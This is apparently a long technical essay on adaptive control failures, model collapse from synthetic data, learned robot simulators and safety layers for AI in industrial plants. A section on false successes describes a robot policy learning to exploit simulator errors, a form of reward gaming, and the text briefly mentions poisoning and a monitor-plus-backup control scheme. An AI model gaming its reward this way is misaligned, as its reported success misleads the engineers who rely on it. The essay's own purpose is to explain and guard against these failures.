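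The MH-96 therefore contributed to the accident in two ways. Its gains were too low above the atmosphere, which kept the thrusters off, and its pitch gain was too high after the spin. Thompson and Welsh put part of the blame on the adaptive feature. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final problem, but the feature was supposed to work despite such limitations.

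Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top and went into a spin, and its gain system developed a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated plane completed the flight despite the same fault.

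The simulation shows that a large enough fault could make the MH-96 lose control, but not that such a fault happened. Thompson and Welsh's flight records show depressed gains and one interruption of about five seconds in the pitch and roll servos, whereas the simulated fault was a lasting loss of 80 per cent on one side. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic controller, so it could not include a pilot misreading a display. The simulated plane never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one recovered and then broke up. Dydek and colleagues go too far when they claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

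### How a small disturbance accumulates in a gain

After the X-15, control theorists developed adaptive rules with proofs of stability. Many of these rules change a gain in proportion to the error multiplied by a signal, such as the plant's output. They are based on the assumption that the gain is wrong if a large output keeps coinciding with a large error.

In the reactor, with b again equal to 1, the target deviation is zero, so the error and the signal are both x. The rule becomes

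k(t+1) = k(t) + γx(t)²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose that γ is 0.1, k starts at 0.7 and the reactor starts one degree too hot. The temperature settles within a few steps, and k stops at about 0.83.

Now add the leaking steam valve from the first section, which contributes a constant 0.1 degrees at every step. No finite gain of this kind can remove the deviation entirely, because x settles at 0.1/(k − 0.2). The rule therefore continues to raise k:

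| Approximate step | Gain k | Loop factor | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 290 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1,080 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| 2,630 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.05 |

This slow movement of a gain is called parameter drift. An operator who watched only the temperature would see it improve for more than 2,600 steps. Then the loop becomes unstable, and any small disturbance starts a growing oscillation. Because x² is positive whichever way the temperature swings, the oscillation raises the gain even faster. The MH-96, by contrast, was designed to lower its gain when it detected an oscillation, and it lost that protection only when large signals masked the oscillation.

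A smaller leak doesn't prevent the drift. Halving the leak makes the drift take four times as long, about 10,500 steps, so a test of a few thousand steps would not reveal it.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive rules were stable for plants whose structure the designer knew exactly. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein then showed in simulations, published in full in 1985, that these rules could fail if the plant contained a small, fast component that the designer had left out of the model.

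In their example, the designer believes that the output y changes at the rate −y + 2u and wants it to change at the rate −3y + 3r, where r is the command. The controller is

u = k₁r − k₂y,

and the right gains are k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1. The adaptive rule has to find them by comparing y with the output of an ideal model. In the designer's equation, any positive k₂ is stable. But the real plant also has a component that responds about fifteen times faster than the rest. It slightly delays the effect of u, and because of it the loop becomes unstable when k₂ exceeds about 17.

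When the command is constant, any pair of gains with k₁ = k₂ + 0.5 gives the right steady output, even an incorrect pair such as k₁ = 20.5 and k₂ = 20. Suppose a small sine wave disturbs the output. The wave appears in both the error and y, so their product contains the square of the wave, which has a positive average. This makes k₂ rise slowly, as in the reactor. The gain k₁ rises with it, which keeps the average output close to the command until k₂ passes 17.

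Gains could also grow uncontrollably without any disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues added a sine wave of about two and a half cycles per second to the command. At that frequency, the delays in the real plant invert its response, so the output is lowest when the input is highest. The rule raises k₁ to bring the output closer to the ideal model's, but this pushes the output further away, so the rule raises k₁ again.

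The proofs remained valid, but the counterexample showed that they relied on an assumption no real plant fully meets. The simulations used particular commands and disturbances, so they don't establish how often adaptive controllers fail in use.

### Remedies and their costs

A dead zone stops the adaptation when the error is small. If the reactor's gain stops adapting at deviations below 0.15 degrees, a leak of 0.1 raises it only to about 0.87. This leaves a permanent deviation of 0.15 degrees, which further adaptation would have reduced. The designer also has to know how large the disturbances can be. With a leak above 0.3, the deviation would still exceed 0.15 degrees when the gain reached 2.2, so the dead zone would not prevent instability.

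Leakage is a change to the rule that pulls the gain k back towards a chosen value. For example, the rule could reduce k by 0.1 per cent at every step before adding γx². With the faulty valve, k would settle at about 1.14. But if the valve is repaired and the reactor's temperature stays steady, nothing offsets the reduction, and k falls from 0.7 to below 0.2 in about 1,250 steps. The reactor is then unstable, and the rule raises k again only after the temperature has noticeably risen or fallen. Pulling k towards 0.7 instead of zero avoids this, as long as 0.7 is still a safe gain for the plant.

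Designers can also limit the gain. With a maximum of 1.9, the reactor's loop factor can't go below −0.7, so the drift stops before the loop becomes unstable. But the designer needs to know a safe range in advance, and that range can change. If the cooling becomes 25 per cent more effective, a gain of 1.9 gives a factor of about −1.18. Dydek and colleagues use such a limit in their X-15 controller. An extra term reduces the adaptive gains when their combined size exceeds a preset maximum.

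Inputs that vary enough to identify the right parameters, called exciting inputs, also prevent drift. In the example by Rohrs and colleagues, a slowly varying command would rule out most of the gain pairs that work for a constant command, because the wrong pairs would make the output respond too quickly or too slowly. The resulting errors would pull the gains back, so a small disturbance could shift them only a limited distance.

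Exciting inputs require someone to keep disturbing the plant. The disturbances must also be slow enough for the designer's model to be accurate, because the fast sine wave made the gains run away. Exciting inputs would not help the reactor's simple rule, because it raises the gain whenever the temperature moves.

A controller has to treat actuator limits separately, because they create errors that no change of gain can remove. Dydek and colleagues calculate how much of the error comes from a tail surface reaching its limit, and their controller adapts only to the rest. The calculation requires an accurate figure for the limit. It covers limits on how far a surface can move, but the tail of Adams's X-15 had reached the limit of how fast it could move.

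## Robots trained on sensor data that a model generated

A robot can learn from synthetic sensor data, such as camera images and touch readings generated by a model. This data is cheap, and producing it can't break anything, but it reproduces the model's errors. If engineers train the next model on it, those errors can build up from round to round, as parameter drift does in a controller's gain.

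### A model refitted to its own output

Suppose a reactor's temperature is normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of one degree, so its variance is 1. An engineer fits a normal distribution to 100 readings, using their average as the mean and their mean squared distance from that average as the variance. She then draws 100 new readings from the fitted distribution, discards the old ones and fits again.

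On the whole, readings lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so a variance fitted to 100 readings is on average 1 per cent too small. Every round repeats this loss, so the expected variance after t rounds is 0.99ᵗ times the original, or about 37 per cent of it after 100 rounds.

Rare extremes disappear from the generated data first. When the variance has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value, the standard deviation is about 0.6 degrees. The real reactor strays more than three degrees from its mean about once in 370 readings. If the fitted model's mean had not moved, the model would produce such a deviation about once in 1.4 million readings. A controller trained on its output would have almost no examples of the conditions in which control matters most.

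The average also understates the usual loss, because a few runs keep far more variance than the rest. In a typical run, only about 13 per cent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance at 1, but a typical run still ends at about 36 per cent. The centre of the distribution also wanders, typically by about 0.8 degrees. Larger samples slow these changes, and with 1,000 readings per round, the same loss takes 1,000 rounds.

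*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) made this effect widely known as model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on the output of the one before. The generated text lost its rare content and eventually became repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when each version also trained on a random tenth of the original text.

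### Replacing real readings or keeping them

The engineer loses the spread because she discards the old readings. If she keeps them all and refits on the whole archive, the kth fit uses 100k readings, and the expected variance falls only by a factor of 1 − 1/(100k²). Multiplied over infinitely many rounds, these factors come to about 0.984. A few new measurements in every round also limit the loss:

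| Data used in each fit | Expected variance after 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 readings from the last model | 37% | falls to zero |
| 99 from the last model, 1 new measurement | 68% | 66% |
| 90 from the last model, 10 new measurements | 95% | 95% |
| All readings so far, real and generated | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, 99 per cent of the archive is synthetic after 100 rounds, yet the fit has hardly changed. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They also found that keeping the old data prevented collapse in models of text, images and molecules. The alarming results assume that new data replace the old, which they argued is unrealistic because people seldom delete all their real data.

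The table assumes that the model has the right form, so its errors are purely random. A simulator may instead shift every reading in the same direction by an amount e. Under full replacement, these shifts add up to about 100e after 100 rounds, as in the first section. If the engineer keeps all the data, the total shift reaches only about 4e in that time, but it keeps growing slowly without limit. With ten new measurements in every hundred readings, the total settles at 9e, so adding new measurements is the only one of these methods that limits a systematic error.

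Researchers also disagree about how much synthetic data it takes to do harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved for a regression problem that even a small fixed share can stop a model from improving, however large the training set becomes. For example, the reactor from the first section has a true coefficient of 1.2. If 1 per cent of otherwise similar records come from a simulator whose coefficient is 1.1, the estimate approaches 1.199, and adding more records in the same proportion does not remove this bias. If each record has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias exceeds the random error once there are more than about 10,000 records.

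An error of 0.001 would hardly affect the choice of gain, though. In the first section, where 90 per cent of the records came from the same simulator, the error was 0.09 and the loop became unstable. Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in use, some of which conflict. Under some definitions, a model that stops improving has collapsed, while others require its error to grow without limit.

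### Estimates stored as measurements

A plant's archive can accumulate synthetic data without anyone deciding to use them. When a sensor drops out, software may fill the gap with an estimate. It may also store a soft sensor's estimates in the same table as real measurements.

Suppose half the readings in an archive are filled-in values that lie exactly on a model's predictions. The other half scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of one degree. An engineer who can't tell them apart will calculate a standard deviation of 0.71 degrees. If she sets an alarm at three times that figure, about one in 30 normal readings will set it off, instead of one in 370.

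The filled-in values also preserve old mistakes. Suppose the software used a coefficient of 1.1 to fill in half the reactor's records, and the correct value is 1.2. A new fit gives 1.15, and repeating it gives 1.15 again. But if the archive labels the estimated values, which takes almost no effort, the software can recalculate them after every fit. The coefficient then moves from 1.15 to 1.175, then 1.1875, and gradually approaches 1.2.

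Robot researchers have tested estimated sensor values over short periods. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) needed joint positions for a simulated robot, which had no physical joints to measure. They assumed that each joint had reached its last commanded position. They compared this rule with small neural networks that predicted the positions, each working from its own earlier predictions for 200 steps. One of the networks was the most accurate on 75 recordings of familiar tasks, but the simple rule was the most accurate on 75 recordings of two new tasks.

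That test covers errors within one run. The collapse experiments covered many rounds of retraining, but they used text, images and molecules rather than plant records. Nobody seems to have tested whether years of refitting on filled-in values would damage a model of a real plant, so the calculations here are grounds for caution but don't show that it would.

### Learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, is a model trained to predict what a robot's sensors will show after a given action. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, needs a great many attempts. On a physical robot these are slow, wear out the hardware and often require someone to put the objects back. A simulator can supply the attempts instead:

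1. Engineers record images and actions from the real robot, including failures.
2. They train the simulator to predict the next images from recent images and the next few actions.
3. The policy starts from a recorded image and chooses some actions. The simulator generates the resulting images, and the policy uses them to choose its next actions.
4. A person or a second model, called a reward model, judges whether the generated run succeeded.
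5. Training makes the policy more likely to act as it did in the successful runs, either through behaviour cloning or through reinforcement learning.
6. The engineers test the policy on the robot and may use the new recordings to retrain the simulator.

In step 3, each generated image becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors can compound as they do when a cloned policy drives a van.

In *CTRL-WORLD*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) went through steps 1 to 5 once. They trained their simulator on 95,599 recordings from 564 scenes, about 19,000 of them failures. To make the policy try different things, they reworded its instructions or changed its starting position. People then selected the generated runs that looked successful, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on those. They report that this improved the policy's success by 44.7 per cent.

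A single round like this can pass a simulator's errors to the policy, but it can't cause model collapse, because the simulator never trains on its own output. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) write in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* that retraining the simulator on its own output would add no evidence about the world and would risk collapse. Most of the robot experiments avoid this risk because they update the policy many times but keep the simulator fixed or train it only on new real recordings. Their main danger is that a policy can adapt to the errors of a fixed simulator.

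### How a policy learns from false successes

Guo and colleagues describe a common error in earlier simulators, which sometimes showed an object snapping into the gripper before the gripper had touched it. Suppose a proper grasp lifts a cup in 60 per cent of attempts, both in the simulator and in reality, while closing the gripper two centimetres short of the cup appears to work in 90 per cent of simulated attempts but never works in reality.

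At first the policy closes the gripper short in 5 per cent of its attempts. Overall it succeeds 57 per cent of the time in reality and 61.5 per cent in the simulator, a gap that a test of 100 runs could easily miss. But reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, and the short grasp is rewarded more often in the simulator. As the policy shifts towards that grasp, simulated success rises to 90 per cent while real success falls to zero. Engineers call this exploiting the simulator, although the policy has no information about which simulated successes would fail in reality.

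The simulator in this example predicts the original policy's success quite well, but a learned simulator that is reliable enough to rank policies may be unsafe for training them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes between these two uses.

Some training methods give a false success a lot of weight. One popular method, group relative policy optimization, starts several runs from the same situation. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one run in a group of eight is wrongly counted as a success and the others fail, it scores about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35, so the false success can change the policy more than any other run in the group.

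The way a policy explores can also push the simulator beyond its training data. Zhou and colleagues used RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator, in place of the real world, and trained a policy inside a learned simulator of RoboTwin. Adding separate random noise to every action made the arm jerk, while adding the same random offset to a whole sequence of actions kept its movement smooth. On a task with a bottle, the success rate after 50 updates rose from 70.7 to 91.8 per cent with smooth exploration, but only to 74.2 per cent with jerky exploration. At higher noise levels, smooth exploration also covered more of the workspace, so better predictions by the learned simulator may not explain the whole difference.

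### Simulated and real success

Zhou and colleagues compared success rates in their learned simulator with those on a real robot. They tested two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 runs in each setting. The correlation across the six pairs of success rates was 0.97.

That is encouraging, but there are only six points, and some of the agreement may reflect that certain tasks were harder than others. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the rates are equal, since it would be perfect even if the simulator added 20 percentage points to every success rate. The researchers also made the comparison before training policies by reinforcement learning in the simulator, so it can't show whether the agreement holds after such training.

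Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DexTouch-WM* that their simulator overestimated how well policies perform on a real robot. The simulator predicts both video and the pressure on a robot hand with 320 touch sensors. They tested three policies on four tasks, with ten runs of each combination, and human raters scored every run from 0 to 1. After they adapted the simulator on robot recordings, the average score over the twelve combinations was 0.74 in the simulator and 0.62 on the robot. At placing shoes, a policy called π0.5 scored 0.95 in the simulator and 0.45 on the robot. The simulator scores were this high even though the raters deducted points for visible violations of physics.

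Longer tasks give errors more time to grow. Zhou and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to pack a phone in a box, a task with four stages and about 700 control steps. When the simulator generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Objects drifted out of place or disappeared.

The researchers then started each simulated stage from real recorded images, so that no stage depended on a long series of generated images. The original policy packed the phone in 30 per cent of real runs. Training on full-length simulated runs, with a reward for each stage, raised this to 55 per cent, and training on separate stages raised it to 75 per cent. But the shorter runs helped only when the policy practised all four stages equally. When it practised each stage only as often as it normally reached that stage, success dropped to 20 per cent. Each figure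 comes from 20 runs.

### What the robots gained

Training in a learned simulator can improve a robot's performance in the real world. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy on six tasks, including folding a towel and moving a test tube between racks. They recorded 120 real runs per task to build the simulator, then gave the policy 50 rounds of updates, each using 512 generated runs and no new real data. On the robot, the policy's average success rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent (from 47 to 67 of 120 runs), a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

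The RoboTwin tests show how much real interaction a learned simulator can replace. On the bottle task, training in the learned simulator reached 91.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning directly in RoboTwin reached 94.5 per cent with unlimited interaction, but only 68.8 per cent, slightly below the starting point, when limited to the amount of interaction the learned simulator had needed.

Qin and colleagues tested whether generated recordings can replace real ones. They trained each policy on 200 real recordings of a task, then trained it again with 100 of them replaced by generated versions. They made one set of generated recordings with a simulator adapted to the tasks using only robot recordings, and another with a simulator adapted using equal numbers of robot and human recordings. The table gives the average score over four tasks on the real robot.

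| Policy | All real | Half generated, robot-adapted simulator | Half generated, robot- and human-adapted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

Five of the six averages were lower with generated data. One policy, X-VLA, fell from 0.6 to zero on the task of standing a bottle upright when it trained on data from the second simulator. Each task had only ten runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

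The experiment doesn't show whether the generated half of the data helped or hurt, because the researchers did not train a policy on 100 real recordings alone. It also still required real recordings, since each generated version kept the starting images, touch readings and actions of a real one. The simulator replaced only the later images and touch readings.

The second simulator ranked the three policies more accurately. The correlation between its scores and the real ones averaged 0.84 over the four tasks, against 0.65 for the first simulator. But it produced worse training data overall, so engineers can't assume that a simulator that ranks policies well will also generate good training data.

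### Filtering and weighting generated runs

The simplest safeguard is to keep only the generated runs that appear to succeed. In a RoboTwin test, Zhou and colleagues kept 480 of 512 generated runs and combined them with 401 real successes. After the policy was trained to imitate all of these runs, its success rate rose from 71 to 91 per cent on a fixed set of starting positions, but only from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent on random ones.

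This filter lets false successes through. Suppose the simulator makes a tenth of failures look successful. If a policy really succeeds half the time, 9 per cent of the runs that pass the filter are false successes. If it succeeds a tenth of the time, 47 per cent are. The filter is therefore less reliable for weaker policies, which most need to improve.

A second model can instead estimate how reliable each generated run is. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained such a model by replaying recorded actions in their simulator and comparing the generated images with the real ones. The model's training target combined measures of image content, depth, movement and picture quality. Once trained, the model scores each short generated clip without needing real images for comparison. The score, H, ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a less reliable clip. The method then multiplies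 the clip's reward by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

As a check, people labelled 50 clips and judged 18 of them wrong. Given one wrong clip and one correct one, the model ranked the wrong one as less reliable about 94 per cent of the time. A measure of picture quality alone did so only 31 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. In this small sample, the wrong clips tended to look better than the correct ones.

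Practising in the learned simulator raised average success on three sets of tasks in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from the backdoor experiments, from 48.7 per cent to 60.9 per cent without the weighting and 63.7 per cent with it. Most of the gain therefore came from the practice rather than the weighting. The weighting helped on two sets of tasks and slightly hurt on the third, which needed a stronger penalty. Engineers would have to find the right penalty strength by testing.

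On one set, the success rate without the weighting rose to 54.2 per cent after 120 updates, then fell to 49.6 per cent after 200. With the weighting, it stayed between 52 and 53 per cent. The policy's adaptation to the simulator's errors could explain the fall, but so could ordinary variation in training.

When successes are rare, the formula can fail to penalise a doubtful one. If two runs in a group of eight appear to succeed, with H scores of 0.1 and 0.8, an α of 0.3 makes their rewards 0.97 and 0.76. After the group calculation, the doubtful run counts about 28 per cent less than the other. But if the doubtful run is the only apparent success and the rest get zero reward, it scores about 2.5 whatever its reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty.

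Chen and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real G1 robot. The original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 runs, the policy trained without weighting in 29, and the policy trained with weighting in 32. These differences are too small to rule out chance.

### Mixing in fresh real data

In *HaWMPO* the simulator stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may start taking actions that the simulator's training data hardly cover. Retraining the simulator on the policy's latest real runs can correct this, and *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does so continually. While the robot practises, a separate process slightly changes the robot's recorded actions, generates video of what would have happened and adds the result to the training data.

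To limit the effect of the generated data, the method caps their share of the training data at 30 per cent and keeps it smallest while the policy's choices are still very random. It also balances generated successes and failures, so that false successes are less likely to make the policy's estimates too optimistic.

The researchers compared this with a reinforcement-learning method that uses only real runs, with a person stepping in when needed. With both real and generated runs, average success over five tasks was 82 per cent rather than 56, and average training time was 64 minutes rather than 83. When the policy was trained only on runs generated by the same simulator, using another method, average success was 69 per cent. On the hardest task, moving a ring from one peg to another, the success rate was 10 per cent with real runs only, 23 per cent with generated runs only and 42 per cent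 with both.

The simulator also needed data from real practice. When Xue and colleagues trained it only on human demonstrations, it predicted images poorly. Adding the robot's own runs reduced the average squared error per pixel by a factor of roughly 90. Like ALVINN's recordings of good driving, demonstrations contain few recoveries from mistakes, so a simulator trained on them has few examples from which to predict what happens when something goes wrong.

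A test on the insertion task suggests that the limits on generated data matter, although the results are uneven:

| Training method | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 63% | 60 min |
| Real and generated data, all controls | 95% | 30 min |
| Without the schedule for the generated share | 61% | 48 min |
| Without balancing successes and failures | 76% | 36 min |
| Without either control | 86% | 69 min |

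Removing both controls did less damage than removing either one alone, which is hard to explain if each control simply prevents some harm. The run without either control was also the longest, so it had more time to recover. At least on this task, generated data could greatly improve a policy, but without the schedule, adding generated data produced no gain in final success over real data alone.

### Plausible videos and missing data

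In November 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether realistic video leads to good decisions. Their planner generates a video for each possible action, predicts the outcome and chooses the action that looks best. They scored its choices by regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one.

In a simulated block-pushing task, the 22 per cent of decisions whose generated videos were closest to the real images, pixel by pixel, had an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest. The more accurate-looking videos led to worse decisions. This can happen because a video can match almost every pixel of the table and still show the block in the wrong place.

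Kim and colleagues propose a different test, which asks how well the training data cover the actions under comparison. Roughly, the planner trusts its choice over an alternative if

predicted advantage − ε × D > 0,

up to a small tolerance. Here ε is the model's typical error on its training data, and D grows when either action is rare in those data. For two single actions that make up shares p and q of the data in the same situation, D is √(1/p + 1/q).

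Suppose the predicted advantage is 0.2 and ε is 0.05. If each of the two actions makes up half the data, D is 2. Subtracting ε × D from the predicted advantage leaves 0.1, so the choice can be trusted. If the chosen action makes up only 0.5 per cent of the data, D is about 14.2 and the result is −0.51, because the evidence for the same predicted advantage is much weaker. In the block-pushing task, 22 per cent of decisions passed this test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

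More computation doesn't make up for missing data. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0.5 and the predictions are off by 0.1 on average, in either direction. The highest prediction will typically be about 0.75, although that action is no better than the others. Considering more actions would tend to raise the highest prediction without finding a better action. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 16 to 128, regret fell from 0.45 to 0.30 where the data partly covered the actions, but did not improve where coverage was low (0.75 and 0.77).

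New data helped much more. Adding 300 real clips chosen to fill the gaps cut regret under low coverage from 0.73 to 0.29. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions worked almost as well (0.31), because nearly every action lacked data. Collecting clips where the model's uncertainty was highest cut regret only to 0.38, because its uncertainty can be low even for rare actions that it predicts wrongly. Another 300 clips from the old policy also gave 0.38.

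The same weakness affects uncertainty penalties, which make the planner prefer actions whose predictions vary less. The table gives the average regret over four sets of tests. Coverage is the share of training clips that show something other than the old policy's default action.

| Method | 0.5% coverage | 5% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| New clips only, where data are missing | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
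| Penalty for varying predictions | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Penalty based on ten separate models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Full method of Kim and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Kim and colleagues gave the penalty methods the same new clips at the lowest coverage, so the clips probably account for most of those methods' improvement there. At higher coverage, the simple penalty did slightly worse than no safeguard because it also discourages good actions. Using ten models gave better results but took about ten times the computation. The full method, which also gives rare actions more weight in training and averages more predictions, had the lowest regret throughout.

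These results come mostly from simulated tasks in which the planner chooses one action for the whole video and never corrects it. One of the four sets used real robot video, for which a separate model had to estimate the outcomes of actions the robot had not taken. The coverage test also needs a fair estimate of the model's error, which is hard to get for actions that barely appear in the data.

Only a test on the physical robot shows the combined effect of errors in the simulator, the reward model and the robot itself. Engineers would need about 290 runs of each policy to distinguish reliably between success rates of 70 and 80 per cent, but most of the robot results here come from 10 or 20 runs per task. Generated runs can't replace physical tests, because a policy that has learned to exploit a simulator will also score well in it.

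## Why errors cost more close to the process, and what guidance and law require

The harm a learned model's error can do depends partly on how close the model is to the physical process. A laboratory robot that has learned to grasp objects wrongly usually does nothing worse than drop a cup, and a researcher can switch it off. A similar error in a chemical plant or on a power grid can wreck equipment or injure people. The December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight other agencies sorts uses of AI by their distance from the process, using a scheme plant engineers already knew.

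### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model divides a plant's devices and networks into levels, from sensors and valves at Level 0 to the company's business networks at Levels 4 and 5. The table summarises the guidance's examples of AI at each level.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | None that acts; the devices supply training data |
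| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives and production-management systems | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
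| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide computers | Language models and agents that analyse exported data or plan work |

Most of these models advise people rather than act on the plant. In a fictional example in the guidance, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk is that someone replaces equipment too early. At Level 1, an error of the same size could trip the generator.

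CISA advises that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. It also prefers that plants send data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the plant.

### Drift, poisoning and fallback in the guidance

The guidance advises operators to guard against model drift by setting safe bounds for the equipment, logging the model's inputs and outputs, and continuing to check its accuracy. It recommends guarding against poisoning with access controls, encryption and regular updates to the list of attacks that a plant prepares for. It mentions dependence on synthetic data only briefly and gives no test for how much is too much. CISA also tells operators to keep refining their models with new plant data, which is sound advice only if retraining has safeguards.

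The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of a plant without a person in the loop. A safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state should bring in an operator if a model changes the control logic itself. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how poor the model's output must be before they switch.

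CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to control the process manually. It suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

### Why nearness could matter

The closer a controller is to the process, the less time there is to intervene. In the reactor with the weak gain of 0.15, the deviation grows by 5 per cent a step, and the leaking valve adds 0.1 degrees each time. Suppose an alarm sounds at 5 degrees above the target, the vessel is in danger at 10, and the cooler can remove at most 1.5 degrees per step. The alarm sounds at step 26 and the deviation passes 10 degrees at step 37, but the operator has to act within four steps of the alarm. This is because full cooling lowers the temperature only while 0.2x + 0.1 is less than 1.5, where x is the deviation in degrees. That requires x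 to be below 7, and the reactor passes 7 degrees above the target at step 31. If a step lasts one second, nobody could diagnose the fault in time.

The effects can also be irreversible, as in an explosion, whereas a planner can recalculate a bad forecast before anyone uses it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, the European Commission must consider how reversible an injury would be when it decides which kinds of machine need special assessment.

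Near the process, one sensor often serves several purposes. Suppose the reactor has no leak and a good gain of 0.7, but its only thermometer reads 5 degrees too low. The controller holds the reactor 7 degrees above the target, while the thermometer shows it only 2 degrees above. The alarm and the archive use the same thermometer, so the alarm stays silent and the archive records 2 degrees. An engineer who later studied those records would find exactly the pattern that a leaking steam valve leaves, so she might repair the valve and retrain the controller on the false readings.

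Repairs can also be slow. Many plants run old equipment, and CISA recommends testing an AI system first on separate test equipment, then on a realistic copy of the plant's controls, and only then in production. A corrected model would need the same tests, and meanwhile the plant would have to run without the model or stop.

Operators have to find out what went wrong before they can repair a model. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that many operators record too little to find the cause of an incident, and that autonomous decisions will make causes harder to find. He cites data from his company, Dragos, in which organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells security for industrial plants, and the figures concern ransomware,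 not faulty models. Organisations that monitor well may also be better prepared in other ways.

### Three replies

Many processes, such as heating an apartment, are slow. If each step of the reactor lasted an hour, the operator would have four hours after the alarm instead of four seconds. But extra time helps only if somebody notices the problem, and a drifting gain can look like an improvement until the loop becomes unstable.

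Physical laws also give engineers a check that a purely digital system lacks, such as the balance check on the water tank. But a thermometer that always reads 5 degrees too low breaks no physical law, so engineers would find the error only if they had a second measurement or knew that the valve was sound.

The third reply is that plants already have interlocks, fixed devices that block a dangerous action or shut the process down. A working interlock can limit the loss from a bad controller to a few hours of production. This is probably the strongest reply, but it depends on how independent the interlock is of the controller.

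Errors far from the process can also cause serious harm. A poor day-ahead forecast can leave a grid short of reserve, and a Level 3 maintenance model that misses a failing relief valve could leave a plant without its last protection. The Purdue level is therefore only a rough guide to risk. A more useful test is whether people or safety devices have time to detect the error and act before the harm becomes irreversible.

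### How four protective layers work

The reactor can illustrate the main protective layers. Its temperature again follows 1.2x + u, without a leak. The heater and cooler can change it by at most 1.5 degrees per step, and the danger point is still 10 degrees.

A hard limit restricts each command, here to 1.5 degrees per step, whatever the controller outputs. This works well on a plant that settles by itself. If the temperature followed 0.8x + u and started on target, no series of commands could push it more than 1.5/(1 − 0.8) = 7.5 degrees away. On the real reactor, a hard limit can't prevent a runaway, because deviations grow without any command. The limit also restricts cooling, so once the temperature is more than 7.5 degrees above target, even the maximum cooling allowed no longer lowers it.

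A separate safety system has its own thermometer, simple fixed logic and its own means of stopping the reaction, such as a tank of emergency coolant. Suppose the coolant takes two steps to work. An engineer who wants to set the trip point at 4.5 degrees would check the worst case:

1. The temperature is just under 4.5 degrees, so the system does not act, and the controller then applies full heating. The next temperature is 1.2 × 4.5 + 1.5 = 6.9 degrees.
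2. The safety system cuts off the heater and releases the coolant.
3. During the two steps before the coolant works, the temperature rises to 8.3 and then 9.9 degrees, just below the danger point.

The plant can also switch to a simple backup controller that engineers have shown to work over a stated range. The learned controller runs the reactor in normal conditions, while a monitor checks whether the backup, u = −0.7x, could still bring the temperature down. The backup can do so from any temperature below 7.5 degrees. One step of full heating from 5 degrees would take the reactor to exactly 7.5, so the monitor has to switch before the reading reaches 5. Below 5 degrees, the learned controller can give any command, even a poisoned one, and the backup can still bring the temperature down afterward.

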